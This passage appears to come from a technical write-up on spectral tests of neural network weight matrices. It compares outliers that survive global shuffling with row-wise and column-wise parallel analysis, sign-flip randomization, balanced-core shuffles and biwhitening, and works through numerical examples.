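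Comparing networks with and without weight decay is more informative. Without it, the first layer of the MNIST network had an average of 7.5 traps in the late phase, with a standard deviation of 5.6. With a weight decay of 0.01, it had 2, and test accuracy fell much less. This fits the idea that traps do damage, but weight decay also limits large weights directly, so it could reduce the traps and the overfitting separately.

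The result does not depend on a single shuffle. Prakash and Martin report that repeating the randomization changed the counts slightly but left them near zero in the early phases and clearly above zero in the late phase. They describe this only qualitatively.

To test whether a trap affects the model, they map its direction back to the unshuffled layer and replace it with a random vector. They then feed random inputs to the original and altered models and measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their output distributions, which requires no real data. In the three small settings, they also measured the change in test accuracy, which closely tracked the divergence within each model.

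Their labels for the results are misleading, though. They call a trap harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, and benign if replacing it makes little difference. Replacing most traps either lowered test accuracy further or had little effect. A "harmful" trap is therefore one the model relies on, and removing it may make the model worse.

The clearest sign of harm comes from the MNIST network, which late in training classified almost any random noise as a 5. Replacing one first-layer trap direction weakened a similar bias on real test images. When the researchers removed such traps and resumed training, the traps typically came back.

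Prakash and Martin also scanned OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and found many traps across their layers. They suggest the models may be overfitting, but call the result screening evidence that does not establish harm. They report the replacement test only for the three small settings, so it is unclear how many of the gpt-oss traps affect the models' outputs.

### What traps consist of

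As the planted examples showed, two main features of the entries can produce an outlier after a global shuffle: a nonzero grand mean and very large individual entries. The shuffle removes any alignment between rows or columns, so a trap is not a correlation among weights in the ordinary sense. Prakash and Martin similarly attribute surviving outliers to a "pure-magnitude" signal.

A single giant entry can produce a trap, so a trap does not always imply an unusually large mean, contrary to what Martin and Hinrichs write. The planted entry of 158 moves the mean of its matrix by only 0.00016, about a two-hundredth of the shift that would produce a trap by itself. Most rank-one perturbations do not survive shuffling, though Prakash and Martin attribute traps to them. The balanced rank-one signal in the earlier table had a strength of 158 and left no outlier. A rank-one perturbation survives if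 it is nearly constant across the matrix or concentrated in a few entries.

Counting the traps helps distinguish these causes. A mean shift adds one rank-one matrix to the shuffled copy, so it can produce at most one outlier. At least eight of the nine traps in the MNIST network's first layer must therefore have come from the sizes of individual weights. For a matrix with only one trap, subtracting the grand mean and repeating the test would show which cause produced it. Martin and Hinrichs say a mean shift may be harmless, since training does not explicitly control the mean, and suggest that recentering may help.

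### The single-entry theorem

Prakash and Martin prove that one sufficiently large weight guarantees a trap in a large enough matrix. In an m by n matrix with noise level s, a weight is large enough if its absolute value exceeds the bulk edge, s(√m + √n), by a fixed proportion as the matrix grows.

Shuffling moves the largest entry but does not change its size, so the column where it lands has a length of at least *a*. The largest singular value is never smaller than a column's length, so it lies beyond the edge.

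The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a 1000 by 1000 matrix with s = 1, it requires an entry above 63.2. But a matrix with one nonzero entry has rank one, so the threshold of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi applies, and an entry above 31.6 already produces an outlier. An entry of 50 gives a singular value of about 70, but the column that contains it has a length of only about 59, so the argument in the proof does not cover this case.

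Prakash and Martin misstate this threshold when they connect their theorem to the wider theory. They write that a rank-one signal separates from the noise precisely when its strength equals the bulk edge. In their notation, where θ is the strength divided by √n and γ = m/n, this means θ² = s²(1 + √γ)², whereas the standard condition is θ² = s²√γ. For a square matrix, their threshold for the strength is twice the correct one, and for any other shape it is more than twice. The theorem still holds, but it covers only part of the range in which large weights produce traps.

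The difference matters for the paper's own network. Late in training, its first layer contained weights as extreme as −14.78 and +5.67. The initial weights had a standard deviation of about 0.165. If most weights kept roughly that spread, the theorem applies only to entries above about 7.0 in magnitude, while the standard threshold is about 3.3. Both weights would then be large enough to produce outliers, but the theorem would cover only −14.78.

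Counting the entries above the standard threshold, s(mn)^(1/4), and adding one if the grand mean exceeds s/(mn)^(1/4), should give roughly the number of traps without computing any singular values. Prakash and Martin argue against inspecting the largest weights directly because any cutoff would be arbitrary and depend on the scale and shape of the matrix, but this threshold takes both into account.

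The estimate is approximate because large entries can interact. If ten of them are scattered at random over a 200 by 784 matrix, the chance that at least two share a row or column is about one in four. These overlaps may be one reason trap counts vary between shuffles.

### The self-averaging interpretation

Prakash and Martin explain traps as a failure of self-averaging, which does not require the traps to be correlations. In statistical physics, a quantity is self-averaging if its relative variation between samples disappears as the system grows, so one large sample represents the rest. The spectrum of ordinary noise is self-averaging, which is why they use the Marchenko-Pastur curve as their baseline. Outliers in the shuffled matrix mean that a few weights or directions disproportionately influence its statistics.

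This describes the late MNIST network reasonably well. If most first-layer weights kept their initial spread, the weight of −14.78 alone accounts for about 5% of the layer's summed squares, although the layer has 156,800 weights. If the layer were split randomly in half, the half containing that weight would then have a noticeably larger sum of squares.

It is harder to show that unrepresentative weights lead to poor performance on new data. Prakash and Martin argue that if test error depends strongly on a few dominant directions, it too may fail to average out. They say this can happen when a direction is concentrated on a few coordinates, or when it is spread over many but carries much of the total variance. They claim only that traps could cause this failure, and they found that a trap's concentration is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. The shuffled spectrum is good evidence that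 some weights are unusually large, but the evidence for a link to overfitting comes mainly from the timing in three small settings and from the replacement experiments.

### Unequal scale after a global shuffle

A global shuffle removes differences in scale among rows and among columns. If a long tail disappears after the shuffle, it may have come only from large weights concentrated in a few rows or columns, rather than from correlation.

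Trap counts also respond to unequal scale, but erratically, since a single oversized column can produce no traps or many. In the planted matrix with one column five times too large, that column's entries rarely exceed 17, so the shuffled copy has no traps. Multiplying the column by 50 instead raises the bulk edge of the shuffled copy to about 118. Around 18 of the column's entries individually exceed that value, and the shuffle scatters them over different rows and columns, where each produces a separate outlier.

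This complicates the gpt-oss results in particular, because rows and columns in transformers often differ in scale. It would be useful to check where the largest entries were before the shuffle. If most came from the same few rows or columns, unequal scale would be the simplest explanation for the traps.

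## Row-wise and column-wise shuffling when scales differ

Shuffling weights only within rows or only within columns preserves the scales of those rows or columns. Statisticians have long shuffled data tables within columns as part of parallel analysis, and their results show when this kind of shuffle works and when it fails.

Parallel analysis is a method for deciding how many factors the data support in factor analysis, which tries to explain many measured variables, such as students' test scores, by a few hidden factors, such as skills. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes Horn's original 1965 method, which simulated random data with the same variances as the real data but no correlations, and kept the factors that exceeded the simulated average. *Remarks on Parallel Analysis* (Buja and Eyuboglu, 1992) recast the method as a permutation test that shuffles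 each column of the data table independently and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

In its usual form, the test makes 19 shuffled copies of the table. It keeps the first component if the table's largest singular value exceeds that of every copy. It then compares the second-largest values in the same way, and so on, stopping at the first failure. If the table is pure noise and satisfies the column-wise hypothesis, the chance of keeping any component is one in 20.

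### Samples, features and weights

The natural way to shuffle a data table is within each column. Each column holds one feature with its own unit and spread, so swapping a person's height with a weight would be meaningless. Each row holds one sample, drawn independently from the same population, so if no hidden factor links the features, every reassignment of the heights to the people is as likely as the real one.

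Each row of a weight matrix belongs to a particular output and each column to a particular input, so neither are samples, and training can give either side unequal scales. The hidden units of a feed-forward block come closest to samples, because reordering them, together with their weights in both matrices, leaves the network's function unchanged. But they can still differ in scale. If one unit's row of incoming weights is large throughout, shuffling each column independently scatters those weights over other rows. Applying parallel analysis to a matrix with outputs as rows therefore treats the outputs as samples, an assumption that the matrix may not satisfy.

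### When permutation finds the right components

Parallel analysis performed well in simulations long before anyone could explain why. In *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, Dobriban (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, it selects every perceptible factor with probability approaching one, and selects no factor whose singular value is below the noise level by a fixed margin. A factor is perceptible if its singular value in the data exceeds the largest singular value of the noise by a fixed margin as the table grows.

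The argument splits the data into a low-rank signal S and noise N. Shuffling acts on the two separately, so the shuffled table is the shuffled signal plus the shuffled noise. Two things then have to hold:

- The shuffled noise must have the same distribution as the original noise, which is the column-wise hypothesis described earlier.
- The largest singular value of the shuffled signal must shrink to zero relative to that of the noise.

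If both hold, the largest singular value of a shuffled copy estimates the noise level, and the test keeps whatever exceeds it.

The theorem's second requirement is that the signal consists of a fixed number of factors, none of them too strong, and that each factor involves many features. A factor that involves a single feature occupies one column, and shuffling that column leaves its length unchanged. In Dobriban's simulations with 500 samples and 300 features, however, the method tended to find the right number of factors once a factor involved about six features.

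Parallel analysis misses smaller factors for two reasons. Some, like the signal of strength 30 in the 1000 by 1000 example, are too weak to raise a singular value above the noise, and no test based on the largest singular value can find them reliably. Others would be visible against the noise alone, but a stronger factor hides them.

The theorem also doesn't cover singular values right at the noise level. Dobriban used a single shuffled copy in some simulations, and the method often selected a factor even when the signal was close to zero. A singular value of pure noise exceeds its counterpart in one shuffled copy about half the time, so a weight analysis with a single copy should count only singular values that clearly exceed their shuffled counterparts.

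### How strong signals hide weak ones

Dobriban uses the name shadowing for the problem noted earlier, in which shuffling turns a strong signal into extra noise that hides weaker ones. A signal of strength θ, spread evenly over an m by n matrix, becomes noise of variance θ²/(mn), which has a bulk edge of

θ(1/√m + 1/√n).

For a 1000 by 1000 matrix, this is about 6.3% of θ. Its square adds to the square of the original noise edge, so a very strong signal hides other components with less than about 6% of its strength. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the figure is about 3%. Shadowing is therefore mainly a concern for matrices with one dominant direction. Dobriban's two-factor simulation roughly agrees with this rule, which predicts a breakdown at a ratio on the order of ten for his smaller table. He kept one clearly visible factor fixed and strengthened the other. The method started missing the weaker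 factor when the other was about four times as strong, and missed it consistently beyond a ratio of about six.

One remedy is deflation, which subtracts the largest component once it has passed the test and recomputes the noise level from what remains. In simulations by Dobriban and Owen, deflation still found weaker factors when very strong ones were present, though it selected slightly too many factors on average.

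Deflation can fail badly on real data. Dobriban and Owen analysed 9,730 genetic variants in 1,043 people from 51 populations. Ordinary parallel analysis selected 212 components. Deflation selected 1,042, the maximum possible, because each subtraction lowered the threshold enough for the next component to pass. A stricter version, which subtracts a component only if its direction can be estimated accurately from the data, selected four. Dobriban and Owen consider this conservative, since at least the first eight components showed clear clusters of people. Deflation could fail in the same way on a trained weight matrix whose spectrum has a long tail, because there is no gap at which to stop.

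### What happens to unequal rows

Parallel analysis allows for differences in scale between columns but not between rows, because a column-wise shuffle gives every entry its column's average variance. A row that was noisy throughout therefore ends up no noisier than the others.

Hong and colleagues prove that this averaging determines the spectrum of the shuffled noise. Their theorem assumes that the entries are independent and mean-zero with bounded fourth moments, that the matrices grow with their proportions fixed, and that the distribution of the columns' average variances converges. The singular values of the shuffled noise then have the same limiting distribution as those of Gaussian noise in which every entry has its column's average variance. This limit is the generalized Marchenko-Pastur law, which extends the ordinary law to columns of unequal variance.

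For an m by n matrix with column variances v₁ to vₙ, the law takes the form of an equation:

z = −1/q + (1/m) Σ_j v_j / (1 + v_j q).

Here z is a position on the axis of squared singular values divided by m. The quantity q is the Stieltjes transform at z, a function that encodes the whole distribution. The upper edge is the smallest value of z for q between −1/v_max and 0, where v_max is the largest column variance. Writing q as −a and multiplying by m gives the bulk edge σ₊ in the units used here:

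σ₊² = the minimum over a of m/a + Σ_j v_j / (1 − a v_j), with a between 0 and 1/v_max.

If every variance is 1, the minimum is (√m + √n)², the square of the ordinary edge. If the row variances differ, the formula is the same except that m and n are swapped and the sum is over the row variances.

Hong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 500 by 800 matrix of pure noise. Half of its rows have variance 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The expression to minimize is

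800/a + 25/(1 − 0.1a) + 225/(1 − 0.9a).

The minimum is about 1,777, at a = 0.712, so the true noise edge is about 42.2. A column-wise shuffle gives every entry a variance of 0.5, so the shuffled matrix's edge is √0.5 × (√500 + √800), or about 35.8. Roughly 30 of the original matrix's 500 singular values lie between the two edges. Someone comparing the matrix with its shuffled copies would attribute these values to structure, even though the matrix's entries are independent.

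The same error occurs when the data contain a signal. In another example by Hong and colleagues, parallel analysis correctly found one component when the noise was uniform, but found eleven when the noise was strongest in the lower left of the matrix and weakest in the upper left.

They also varied the size of such a difference in simulations with 500 rows and 300 columns. In 240 of the columns, the noise variance was 1 − Δ in the upper half of the rows and 1 + Δ in the lower half. In the other 60, it was 1 throughout. Each column's average variance was therefore always 1, so increasing Δ raised the edge of the true noise but not that of the noise in the shuffled copies. Parallel analysis was accurate for small Δ but selected far too many components for large Δ.

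Averaging and shadowing can also affect the same data in opposite directions. Hong and colleagues applied parallel analysis to 5,000 quasar spectra measured at 1,081 wavelengths, where the noise varied across both spectra and wavelengths. Comparing singular values rank by rank selected 133 components, while comparing every singular value with the largest shuffled one selected only one component, probably because the shuffle had not suppressed the strongest component enough. A plot of the singular values showed two well above the rest and two more slightly above the remainder.

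### Unequal rows and columns in a weight matrix

A column-wise shuffle of weights accounts for unequal column scales but makes unequal row scales look like structure. A row-wise shuffle does the reverse. The table shows the resulting bulk edges for 1000 by 1000 matrices of independent noise with an average variance of 1. "Unequal" means that half of the rows or columns have three times the scale of the other half.

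| Noise matrix | True edge | Global shuffle | Row-wise shuffle | Column-wise shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal rows | 73.2 | 63.2 | 73.2 | 63.2 |
| Unequal columns | 73.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 73.2 |
| Unequal rows and columns | 82.8 | 63.2 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

In the last row, the noise exceeds all three nulls. A matrix can therefore pass both the row-wise and the column-wise test without containing any spectral correlation, meaning alignment beyond what the scales of its rows and columns produce. Sign randomization avoids this problem for this kind of noise because it leaves every magnitude in place.

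The figure of 82.8 comes from equations that *High-dimensional analysis of ridge regression for non-identically distributed data* (Bigot, Dabo and Male, 2025) takes from earlier work on random matrices. These equations give the spectrum of large matrices of independent noise for any variance profile, the table of the entries' variances. If all rows have the same total variance and all columns do too, the spectrum follows the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law, even if the variances differ from entry to entry. For example, a checkerboard of high-variance and low-variance entries has the same bulk spectrum as noise with equal variance in every entry. So for independent noise, unequal row and column scales are the main thing to check before choosing a shuffle, and finer patterns of variance matter much less.

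Even small differences in scale can produce significant results. Suppose half the rows of a 1000 by 1000 noise matrix have scale 0.9 and half have scale 1.1. The true edge is 64.7, and the edge after a column-wise shuffle is 63.6. This gap is more than four times the typical random variation of the largest singular value, so the test would almost always return its smallest possible p-value. With 4,000 columns instead of 1,000, the true edge is 98.3 and the shuffled edge is 95.3. In general, unequal row scales have a larger effect when the matrix is wide, as do unequal column scales when it is tall.

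Dobriban and Owen suggest ignoring components that exceed the noise edge by less than about 5%, because they are unlikely to be worth interpreting. This margin would remove both of these false alarms, whose gaps are about 2% and 3%, but not the one in the 500 by 800 example, where the gap is 18%.

The edge formula can also replace the shuffling. Dobriban and Owen estimate each column's variance from the data and compute the generalized Marchenko-Pastur edge directly. In their simulations, this selected the same number of factors as parallel analysis with 19 permutations and ran 10 to 15 times faster than a version with 20. For a weight matrix, the formula gives the edge of the row-wise null from the row variances and the edge of the column-wise null from the column variances. Both edges are easy to compute, and comparing them shows how much the choice of null matters before any shuffling.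 The formula assumes that the matrix has no large row or column means.

### When to subtract the means

A row-wise shuffle keeps each row's mean, and a column-wise shuffle keeps each column's. In parallel analysis, the researcher normally subtracts the column means before shuffling. Dobriban points out that a component that is constant down each column survives every column-wise shuffle, which violates the requirement that shuffling destroy the signal. In a data table, this component is only the average sample, which factor analysis does not try to explain. In a weight matrix, the means may be part of what the network learned, so whether to subtract them depends on the research question.

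To test for structure other than the means, it is safest to subtract them and compare the remainder with shuffled copies of itself. The earlier matrix with planted row means has a largest singular value of 164, and adding a balanced signal of strength 100 produces another singular value of 110. Every row-wise shuffled copy also has a singular value near 164, so a comparison with the null's largest value misses the signal. After the row means are subtracted, the matrix's largest singular value is 110, well above the copies' edge of about 64.

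To test the row means themselves, the researcher subtracts them, shuffles the remainder, and compares the resulting copies with the original matrix, which keeps its means. For the matrix with only planted row means, this gives 164 for the original and about 63 for the copies, a difference that an ordinary row-wise shuffle would hide.

Sometimes the means have no effect on the network's output, as can happen to row means after a normalization layer that subtracts the average of its input. They should then be subtracted from both the original matrix and its shuffled copies, because otherwise a spike could reflect a part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. When the means are no larger than noise would produce, subtracting them makes almost no difference, since it removes only one of the matrix's many directions.

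## Randomizing signs, and other ways to keep both row and column scale

A shuffle within rows or within columns keeps only one set of scales, so noise whose scale varies across both rows and columns can exceed both nulls. Sign randomization keeps both sets because every magnitude stays in place. Hong and colleagues used it in signflip parallel analysis, a procedure for counting signals that they first posted in 2020 and revised in 2026. The procedure follows the permutation version of parallel analysis but replaces the column-wise shuffle with random signs.

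### Signflip parallel analysis

The procedure takes a matrix, a number of copies T, a quantile q between 0 and 1, and an optional margin τ:

1. Make T copies of the matrix. In each copy, flip the sign of every entry independently with probability 1/2.
2. Compute the singular values of the original and of the copies.
3. Compare the original's largest singular value with a cutoff, which is the q-quantile of the copies' largest values plus τ.
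4. If the value exceeds the cutoff, count it as a signal and test the next-largest value. Stop at the first value that fails.

The method has two versions, which differ in the cutoff for the second and later singular values. Pairwise comparison tests the original's kth singular value against the copies' kth values. Upper-edge comparison tests every value against the largest value from each copy, so it needs only one singular value per copy, which saves a lot of time on large matrices. It never selects more signals than pairwise comparison.

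Both versions test the largest value in the same way, so the same false-positive bound applies to both. If the matrix contains only independent noise that is symmetric around zero, the chance of counting any signal is at most

1 − ⌊qT⌋/(T + 1),

where ⌊qT⌋ is qT rounded down. The bound follows from the same ranking argument as the p-value.

For a 5% false-positive rate, the choice with the smallest T is q = 1 and T = 19, as in ordinary parallel analysis, which gives 1 − 19/20 = 0.05. With T = 100, the natural choice of q = 0.95 gives 1 − 95/101, or about 0.059, which is slightly too high. Raising q to 0.96 lowers the bound to 0.0495.

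A higher q normally makes real signals harder to detect. Hong and colleagues found that with q = 1, the method detected a real signal less than half the time in a 50 by 30 matrix. In a 500 by 300 matrix, it detected nearly every signal and produced almost no false positives. Most transformer weight matrices are even larger, so q = 1 is a sensible default for them.

### Why it works

Like a shuffle, sign flipping acts separately on the signal and the noise. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, the flipped noise has the same distribution as the original noise. This holds even if the variance differs from entry to entry, because flipping doesn't move entries and so doesn't average their variances.

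The signal, by contrast, depends on its pattern of signs. Randomly flipping them turns an evenly spread rank-one signal of strength θ into noise with a bulk edge of about θ(1/√m + 1/√n), the same as after a shuffle. In the earlier 1000 by 1000 example, the balanced signal shrinks from 158 to about 10. The square root of the sum of the squares of this value and the noise edge, 63.2, is the null value of 64 in the earlier table.

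Hong and colleagues prove that upper-edge comparison with a small positive margin finds the correct number of signals, with probability approaching one as the matrix grows. The theorem assumes that the noise edge settles to a fixed value and that every signal's singular value exceeds it by a fixed margin. The signals must also be spread out. If signal i has strength θᵢ and unit directions uᵢ and vᵢ, the condition is

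Σᵢ θᵢ (max|uᵢ| + max|vᵢ|)/2 → 0,

where max|uᵢ| is the size of the largest component of uᵢ. For random signals, the expected value of the sum has to shrink to zero. The theorem scales the matrix so that the noise edge approaches a constant, so the sum must become small relative to that edge. For the balanced signal of strength 158, it is about 5, or 8% of the edge. If the same signal sat in a single column, it would be about 81, which is larger than the edge itself.

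When the number of signals is bounded, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the signal's largest row norm and largest column norm both become small relative to the noise edge.

### How it performed in simulations

Hong and colleagues compared the method with seven others on 500 by 300 matrices that contained one signal in a random direction. They varied the signal's strength from zero to about 45, in units where the noise has variance 1. A signal becomes visible at about 20. They ran each setting 100 times, with T = 100, q = 1 and upper-edge comparison.

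The competing methods included ordinary parallel analysis and biwhitening, which rescales the rows and columns before counting signals. BCF and GIC choose the number of signals that minimizes a penalized measure of fit. ACT uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. BEMA0 fits a Marchenko-Pastur curve to the bulk, and BEMA extends this to columns with different variances.

With equal noise variances, every method usually found the signal once it was well above the noise. The false-positive rates in the table come from matrices with no signal. The last column describes a second experiment, with a signal strength of about 34 and the noise from the previous section, whose variance changes between the upper and lower halves of most columns.

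| Method | False positives, 500 by 300 | False positives, 60 by 5000 | Result as variances became unequal, 500 by 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signflip parallel analysis | 0% | 1% | accurate throughout |
| Column-wise parallel analysis | 2% | 1% | too many signals |
| Biwhitening | 8% | 3% | accurate throughout |
| BEMA0 | 8% | 4% | too many signals |
| BEMA | 0% | too slow to run | too few once the imbalance was large |
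| BCF and GIC | 0% | 100% | too many signals |
| ACT | 100% | 100% | too many signals |

Signflip parallel analysis detected weak signals most often among the four methods with no false positives at 500 by 300. Only the two randomization methods kept false positives low at both sizes, and of those two, only sign flipping also worked when variances were unequal.

Sign flipping did not stop strong signals from hiding weak ones. In another simulation, one signal was about 11 times as strong as the noise edge and a second grew from zero. Sign flipping found both in 61% of runs when the second had 22.5% of the first's strength, and in 95% of runs when it had 25%.

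For an evenly spread signal, the formula θ(1/√m + 1/√n) predicts that the second signal will appear at about 12%. The difference arises because random directions are not perfectly even. The largest component of a random unit vector of length 300 is typically about 0.17, compared with 0.058 for an even one. The corresponding column of the signal has norm 0.17θ, which flipping signs cannot reduce. The formula is therefore best treated as a lower estimate of what a strong signal leaves in the null.

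The method also assumes that noise entries are independent. When Hong and colleagues made the noise correlated within blocks of 25 rows and 15 columns, the standard version counted too many signals. A version that gave each block a single random sign remained accurate, but it requires knowing the blocks in advance. On a weight matrix, this version would keep the alignment within each block and test only for alignment between blocks. If the blocks spanned whole rows or columns, flipping their signs would leave the singular values unchanged.

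### Signals that survive sign flipping

A signal confined to one row or one column keeps its norm when its signs change. Every randomized copy therefore contains a spike about as large as the original's, so comparing the original with the copies shows no excess.

If the top left singular vector u₁ of W has an entry close to 1 in absolute value, randomizing signs cannot lower the largest singular value σ₁ by much. Let c be the largest absolute value among the entries of u₁. The corresponding row of W has a norm of at least cσ₁, and every sign-randomized copy keeps that norm, so the largest singular value of every copy is at least cσ₁. The same argument applies to the top right singular vector v₁ and the columns. If c is 0.95, the largest singular value of W is at most about 5% larger than that of any copy.

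Absorption weakens quickly as a signal spreads out. The next table shows this for a signal of strength 158 that covers all the rows but only some of the columns of a 1000 by 1000 matrix of unit-variance noise. The values are large-matrix approximations.

| Columns with signal | Largest singular value, original | Largest singular value, sign-randomized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 164 |
| 10 | 164 | 75 |
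| 100 | 164 | 64 |
| 1000 | 164 | 64 |

With ten columns, the flipped signal still produces a spike in the null, but the original signal's spike is more than twice as large. In general, a signal spread evenly over k columns and all the rows produces a spike in the null only if its strength exceeds √k × (mn)^(1/4), which is 100 for ten columns of this matrix.

It is appropriate for the null to absorb the effect of a single large column when the claim is about alignment beyond what row and column scales produce, since that effect involves no such alignment. But if training enlarged the column because its input was useful, a sign-randomized null cannot reveal that. Comparing the column's norm with its value before training would be a more direct test.

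### Skewed entries and shifted means

The exact false-positive bound requires symmetric noise, but moderate skewness seems to matter little in large matrices. Hong and colleagues note that their theorem still holds for skewed noise if flipping signs doesn't change the noise's limiting edge, which is the case in many random-matrix models. When they repeated the unequal-variance simulation with mean-zero skewed noise from three families of distributions, the results were nearly identical to those for Gaussian noise.

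A nonzero mean matters more, because random signs remove it from the copies. The original then exceeds the null, as it did earlier with the planted grand mean. A large mean also adds noise to the null and can hide weaker signals. If the mean is not of interest, it should be subtracted before flipping the signs.

*Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* uses a variant that partly preserves the mean. One of its controls for the worm's wiring keeps every connection's magnitude and the number of negative connections, but randomizes which connections are negative. This preserves the part of the mean that comes from having more positive than negative entries, but not the part that comes from the positive entries being larger.

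For Gaussian entries with a small shift, the variant keeps about 64% of the mean. With the planted grand mean of 0.158, the original matrix has a largest singular value of 164, while that of the variant's copies would be about 111. The variant reduces the excess caused by a shifted mean but does not remove it. It also doesn't meet the original conditions for independent random signs, because its signs have a fixed total, but it is still a valid permutation test of where the signs fall.

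*Sign Lock-In* (2026), a study of how initial weight signs persist through training, tests the signs alone. It replaces each weight with its sign, +1 or −1, then compares the singular values of small square submatrices, at most 256 by 256, with those of matrices of random signs.

This test can miss a strong signal because it discards the magnitudes. Suppose W = R + 0.158P, where R contains independent random signs and P is a balanced rank-one pattern of plus and minus ones. Every entry of W has the same sign as the corresponding entry of R, so the sign matrix is random. But the largest singular value of W is 164, because entries whose signs agree with P are slightly larger in magnitude than the others. Sign randomization keeps the magnitudes but breaks their link with the signs. The resulting null value is 64, well below 164, which reveals the signal.

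Using submatrices also reduces sensitivity. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix of noise, an evenly spread signal has to be four times as strong to be visible in a 256 by 256 submatrix as it does to be visible in the whole matrix. Random-looking signs are therefore weak evidence that a weight matrix has no spectral correlation.

### Shuffling a balanced core

Another way to keep both scales is to remove them, shuffle what remains and put them back. Ding writes a weight matrix as

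W = s D_r Z D_c,

where s is the root-mean-square size of all the entries, D_r and D_c are diagonal matrices of positive row and column factors, and Z is the balanced core, whose rows and columns all have unit root-mean-square size.

Finding the core starts with dividing W by s, then dividing each row by its root-mean-square size. This makes the rows equal in size but generally leaves the columns unequal. Dividing each column by its own size makes the columns equal but the rows slightly unequal again, so the two steps alternate until both are equal. Ding stops when the remaining relative differences are below one part in a million. If no entry is zero, there is exactly one core, and the row and column factors are unique up to a constant that multiplies all the row factors and divides all the column factors.

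The core gives a randomization with four steps:

1. Balance W to obtain s, D_r, Z and D_c.
2. Apply a global shuffle to Z.
3. Multiply the shuffled core by s and by the original row and column factors.
4. If the copy must have exactly the original row and column norms, rescale its rows and columns alternately until it does.

Without the fourth step, the norms are only approximately right. In a 1000 by 1000 matrix with a Gaussian core and equal column factors, they vary by about 2%. If one column factor is ten times the others, the row norms vary by about 7%, because each row's norm then depends heavily on which entry ends up in that column.

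A more serious problem is that a row's scale depends on more than its balancing factor. As Ding notes, it also depends on how the row's core entries line up with the column factors. Shuffling the core destroys that alignment, so restoring the factors may not restore the scale.

As an example, the table gives the bulk edges of a 1000 by 1000 matrix and its randomized copies. The matrix's entries are independent noise with standard deviation 3 in the upper-left quadrant and 1 elsewhere.

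| Matrix | Bulk edge |
|---|---|
| Original | 138 |
| Sign-randomized | 138 |
| Balanced-core shuffle, factors restored | 120 |
| Balanced-core shuffle, exact norms restored | 136 |

Skipping the fourth step would produce a large false alarm. With exact norms, the gap is about 1.5%, which is still several times the random variation of the largest singular value. Matching both row and column scales does not guarantee a matching edge if the noise variance follows a finer pattern.

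### Comparing the two methods

Sign randomization and the balanced-core shuffle preserve different features and test different hypotheses.

| | Sign randomization | Balanced-core shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Row and column norms | exact | exact only after the final rescaling |
| Position of each magnitude | kept | lost |
| Mean | removed | grand mean of the core kept |
| Hypothesis | signs are random, given the magnitudes | core entries are exchangeable |
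| False-positive guarantee | exact | approximate |

The core shuffle lacks an exact guarantee because the original core is perfectly balanced and its shuffled copies are not. Rebalancing the copies does not provide one, because shuffling and then rebalancing does not satisfy the group condition. A sensible check is to run the whole procedure on simulated noise with the same row and column scales and count how often it detects a signal.

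The two methods have the same effect on four of the six planted structures. Both reproduce the large row and the large column, and break up the balanced signal and the row means. The core shuffle reproduces the grand mean, while sign randomization removes it, so the core shuffle would be the better choice when a uniform shift should not count as structure.

For the sixth structure, a single giant entry, the result depends on the final rescaling. Sign randomization leaves the entry of 158 in place, so every copy matches the original's largest singular value of 164. Balancing shrinks the entry to about 29, because an entry in a row of 1000 with unit root-mean-square size cannot exceed √1000, or 31.6. The original entry is roughly this balanced value multiplied by its row and column factors, about 2.35 each.

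The shuffle then moves the 29 to another position, where it is too small to produce a spike. The row and column that held the entry remain enlarged, so the copies' largest singular value is a little over 80. The original therefore appears to contain a strong signal, although its only unusual feature is one entry. Restoring the exact norms removes this false alarm. The row and column each regain a norm of 161, so the copies' largest singular value is at least 161 and typically slightly above the original's 164.

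The choice is reversed when magnitudes form a pattern across many entries. Sign randomization keeps the whole pattern in the null, whereas the core shuffle breaks up whatever the row and column factors do not explain. Using both can therefore help find the source of a difference. If W exceeds its core-shuffled copies but not its sign-randomized ones, the excess probably comes from the arrangement of magnitudes.

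### Biwhitening

Both methods build a null that matches the original's scales. Landa, Zhang and Kluger (2021), in *Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix*, instead rescale the original so that a standard null applies. They choose row and column factors that give the noise an average variance of 1 in every row and column. Such noise follows the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law, so any singular value above √m + √n counts as signal. Their proof requires the variances to stay within a fixed ratio of one another.

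Landa and colleagues designed the method for count data, such as the number of times each gene appears in each cell. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the variance of each entry equals its mean, so each count is an estimate of its own variance. In a simulated 300 by 1000 matrix with ten signals, the original spectrum had no visible gap, but after rescaling, ten eigenvalues were clearly above the bulk.

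They also compared methods on 500 by 750 Poisson matrices with 20 signals. Signflip and permutation parallel analysis both performed poorly when one signal was much stronger than the rest. Only biwhitening reliably found the correct number of signals in all three settings.

That advantage may not apply to weights, because they provide no separate estimate of the noise variance. When Hong and colleagues applied biwhitening to data with negative entries, they used each squared entry as the estimate. For a weight matrix, this means computing the balanced core and comparing its singular values with √m + √n. The squared entries include the signal as well as the noise, so a strong signal can still hide a weaker one.

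*The Dyson Equalizer* (2023) addresses this problem by estimating the noise scales from the data matrix's resolvent, a kind of shifted inverse. It proves that the resolvent is robust to a low-rank signal of any strength. The method would be worth trying on weight matrices with a dominant direction.

Zeros can also prevent balancing. Landa and colleagues show that a matrix can be balanced if most entries in every row and column are nonzero. Ordinary trained matrices easily meet this condition, but heavily pruned ones may not.

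Comparing the core with shuffled copies of itself, without restoring any scales, avoids the error in the quadrant example. The core and its shuffled copies all have a bulk edge of 63.2. Unlike the fixed cutoff √m + √n, shuffling also accounts for a nonzero mean in the core.

However, balancing changes which signals are visible. Suppose a 1000 by 1000 noise matrix has an average variance of 1, and half of its columns have three times the scale of the other half. The table shows how strong a signal in W must be to produce a spike in W and in its balanced core.

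| Location of the signal | Strength needed in W | Strength needed in the core |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet columns | 54 | 14 |
| All columns equally | 42 | 19 |
| Loud columns | 36 | 42 |

A signal of strength 25 in the quiet columns is not visible in W's spectrum, but it gives the core a singular value of about 74, well above the core's edge. A signal of strength 40 in the loud columns is visible only in W's spectrum.

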